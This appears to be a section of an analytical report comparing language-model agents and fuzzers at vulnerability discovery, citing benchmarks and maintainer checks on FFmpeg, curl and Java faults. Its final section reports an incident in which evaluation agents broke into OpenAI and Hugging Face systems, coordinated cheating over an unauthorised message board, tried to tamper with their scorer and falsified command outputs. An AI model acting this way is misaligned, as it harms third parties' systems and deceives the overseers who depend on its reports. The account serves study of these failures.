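Several research teams later reported that their own tools could find the FFmpeg fault without Mythos Preview, Anthropic's newest model. One analyst used Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the compiled program, without the source code, with a budget of under $12. But the analyst knew where to look, and the prompt named the video format and listed relevant types of memory error. The budget therefore covered a search of one suspicious area, while Anthropic spent $10,000 searching the whole library. The analyst's first attempt failed to connect the parts of the fault. After the analyst refined the tool's rules and tried again, the tool rated the result as plausible but unverified.

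Semgrep, a company that sells code-checking tools, reports in *Needles and haystacks* that it gave five language models eight attempts each at the file containing the OpenBSD fault, and none produced a completely correct finding. The models did much better when they received only the relevant function, which spared them much of the search.

A more systematic search can have a similar effect without hindsight in the prompt. PentesterLab (2026) describes a test by Eddie Zhang on an unpublished fault in phpIPAM, a web application. Frontier language models found the fault inconsistently, and one autonomous agent missed it after almost 12 hours and 60 million tokens. A locally run model found it every time when simple software led it through the code file by file. The test involved only one fault, but it suggests covering all the code can matter more than using the strongest model.

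### Five "confirmed" vulnerabilities in curl

The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data over the internet, independently checked Mythos Preview's accuracy. In May 2026 they received the results of a scan of 178,000 lines of their code. The results listed five "confirmed" security vulnerabilities. After several hours of work, the curl security team accepted one and rated it low in severity. Three were false alarms about behaviour that curl's documentation already described, and the team considered the fifth an ordinary bug. The results also included about 20 other bugs, with very few false alarms.

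Anthropic had encountered no false alarms among the memory errors in FFmpeg, but an automatic checker had confirmed each of those errors. In the curl scan, the language model confirmed its findings by rereading the source code, which made it a weaker evaluator than the automatic checker. The curl scan found no memory errors.

curl's lead developer saw no evidence that Mythos Preview was much better than earlier AI tools. But those tools had already led to between 200 and 300 bug fixes over the previous eight to ten months, so fewer easy faults remained. Somebody outside the project ran the scan, and the lead developer did not know what it had cost. Without that information, it is hard to tell whether the scan found little because little was left or because it did not search for long.

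Maintainers' checks of reports from other systems have had better results. *FuzzingBrain V2* (2026) describes a system that combines language models with fuzzing. The system reported 41 previously unknown vulnerabilities in 19 projects, and maintainers had confirmed 26 of the vulnerabilities and fixed 23.

The lead developer also observed that AI tools find new instances of familiar kinds of error but had not yet reported a new kind. *Agentic Fuzzing* (2026) describes a system that does this deliberately, starting from a known fault and looking for others with the same root cause. Starting from a fault that Google's own agent had found in Google's V8 software, the system found a related one in a different part of V8 that the agent had apparently missed. These searches are exploration in Boden's terms, but the developers had still overlooked each new instance.

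### Fuzzers and language models on the same faults

A fairer comparison gives both methods the same faults to find. OSS-CRS's *CRSBench* describes a benchmark of real and artificial faults in which each system gets 16 processor cores, up to eight hours and three trials. OSS-CRS's *CRSBench Results* compares each project's own fuzzer with an agent that used Claude Opus 4.6, on 304 faults:

| | Agent found | Agent missed |
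|---|---|---|
| **Fuzzer found** | 74 | 6 |
| **Fuzzer missed** | 170 | 54 |

The agent found three times as many faults as the fuzzer, but it missed six that the fuzzer found. A system that ran both together found 12 of the 54 faults that neither had found alone.

Repeating the search helped the agent more than the fuzzer. The agent succeeded in 63% of individual trials and found 80% of the faults at least once in three trials. The fuzzer's corresponding figures were 25% and 26%, so its second and third trials added almost nothing. Extra search therefore seems to have been more useful to the system with more knowledge, although each of the fuzzer's trials was already a very long search.

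The agent and the fuzzer had the same time budget, but the agent spent an average of $17 per trial on the language model, while a full fuzzing trial cost about $5 at the benchmark's average price for computing. The agent may also have seen some of the real faults in its training data.

Fleischer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contextualizing Sink Knowledge for Java Vulnerability Discovery*, tested whether a bigger budget would help the fuzzer. They used 54 known faults in Java programs and counted how many each method triggered:

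| Method | Total cost | Faults triggered |
|---|---|---|
| Fuzzer, 3 cores for 12 hours | $98 | 8 |
| Fuzzer, 50 cores for 24 hours | $3,264 | 8 |
| Fuzzer told where the faults were | $98 | 12 |
| Simple agent told where the faults were | $117 | 16 |
| Fuzzer and agents, using GPT-5-nano | $182 | 27 |
| Fuzzer and agents, using GLM-5 | $392 | 35 |
| Fuzzer and agents, using three leading models | $2,429 to $3,051 | 37 to 41 |

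With 33 times as much computing, the fuzzer reached the faulty code in three more cases but triggered no additional faults. On half of the targets, it reached 95% of its final code coverage within 15 minutes. Many of the remaining faults needed inputs with a strict structure, such as a valid archive file, which random changes tend to break.

This is some of the best evidence that knowledge can matter more than search, but it covers only three of the four combinations needed to separate their effects. Fleischer and colleagues increased the fuzzing only without agents, so they did not measure how much extra fuzzing would add once agents had supplied better inputs. It might add something, since seven faults in the version using GPT-5 appeared only when the agents and the fuzzer worked together. Team Atlanta's *More CPUs Won't Find More Bugs*, by the same researchers, describes a case in which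 an agent produced an archive that almost worked and the fuzzer completed it by making rapid changes.

The agents also searched a good deal. No more than 38% of their attempts to trigger a fault succeeded with the first input, but the leading models reached between 61% and 70% after revising their inputs and adding short bursts of fuzzing. Every version of the system failed on eleven faults, mostly because those faults required very complicated inputs. The researchers built both the system and the test, and planted 15 of the 54 faults themselves.

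Other comparisons used less direct measures of fault-finding. *LLM-Based Invariant Testing for Software Functional Bugs* (2026) reports that tests written with a language model covered more code than OSS-Fuzz, Google's fuzzing service, on most libraries after three hours each. But a test can run a faulty line of code without revealing the fault, as the FFmpeg case shows.

In *FuzzingBrain-Bench V1*, Sheng, Kezic and colleagues (2026) tried to stop language models from substituting search for understanding. Models could reach the program being tested only by submitting inputs through a tool, because the researchers did not want scores to depend on how long a model could fuzz. Of the 77 challenges, Claude Opus 4.8 caused crashes in 60, and none of the three models tested caused any in 13. The benchmark gives credit for any distinct crash, including ones the researchers did not know about. A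 separate count of the crashes unknown to the researchers would measure surprise more directly than the overall score does.

### The Hugging Face incident

Agents can also find unanticipated strategies that affect systems they were not meant to test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company's models compromised parts of its own research infrastructure and of Hugging Face's systems during internal cybersecurity evaluations in July 2026. An unreleased research model with reduced safeguards did most of this.

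OpenAI asked METR, which evaluates AI systems, and the research group Redwood Research to investigate. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board to help each other cheat on their tasks, and that 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*.

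The incident combined a large search with extensive knowledge. Many agents worked in parallel for days, all of them knew a lot about software, and they could use each other's discoveries through the message board. One agent found a way to obtain data from Hugging Face, and hundreds were using it within hours. The figure of 700 participants therefore measures how far the strategy spread rather than how many agents would have found it alone. The reduced safeguards may also have affected which strategies the agents were willing to use.

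The agents' mistaken belief that the automatic scorer would fail them if they had obviously cheated also contributed to the attack. Their most common reason for joining was to learn how the scorer worked so that they could trick it or tamper with it. If they had understood the scorer better, they might have had less reason to attack Hugging Face.

The investigators had unusual access but saw only part of the event. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three of them worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI limited their work to the events of July 7 to 13. Greenblatt adds that agents had used unauthorised message boards during training since May, and that the compromise of OpenAI's infrastructure continued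 after July 13. Agents had deliberately falsified command outputs in more than 7% of the transcripts, although the examples the investigators saw were obvious tests.

The July incident is only one case, so researchers would have to repeat the evaluation in a sealed copy of the systems to separate the causes. They could vary the number of agents, the language model, and whether the agents can exchange messages, then count how many groups get into a system outside their task.
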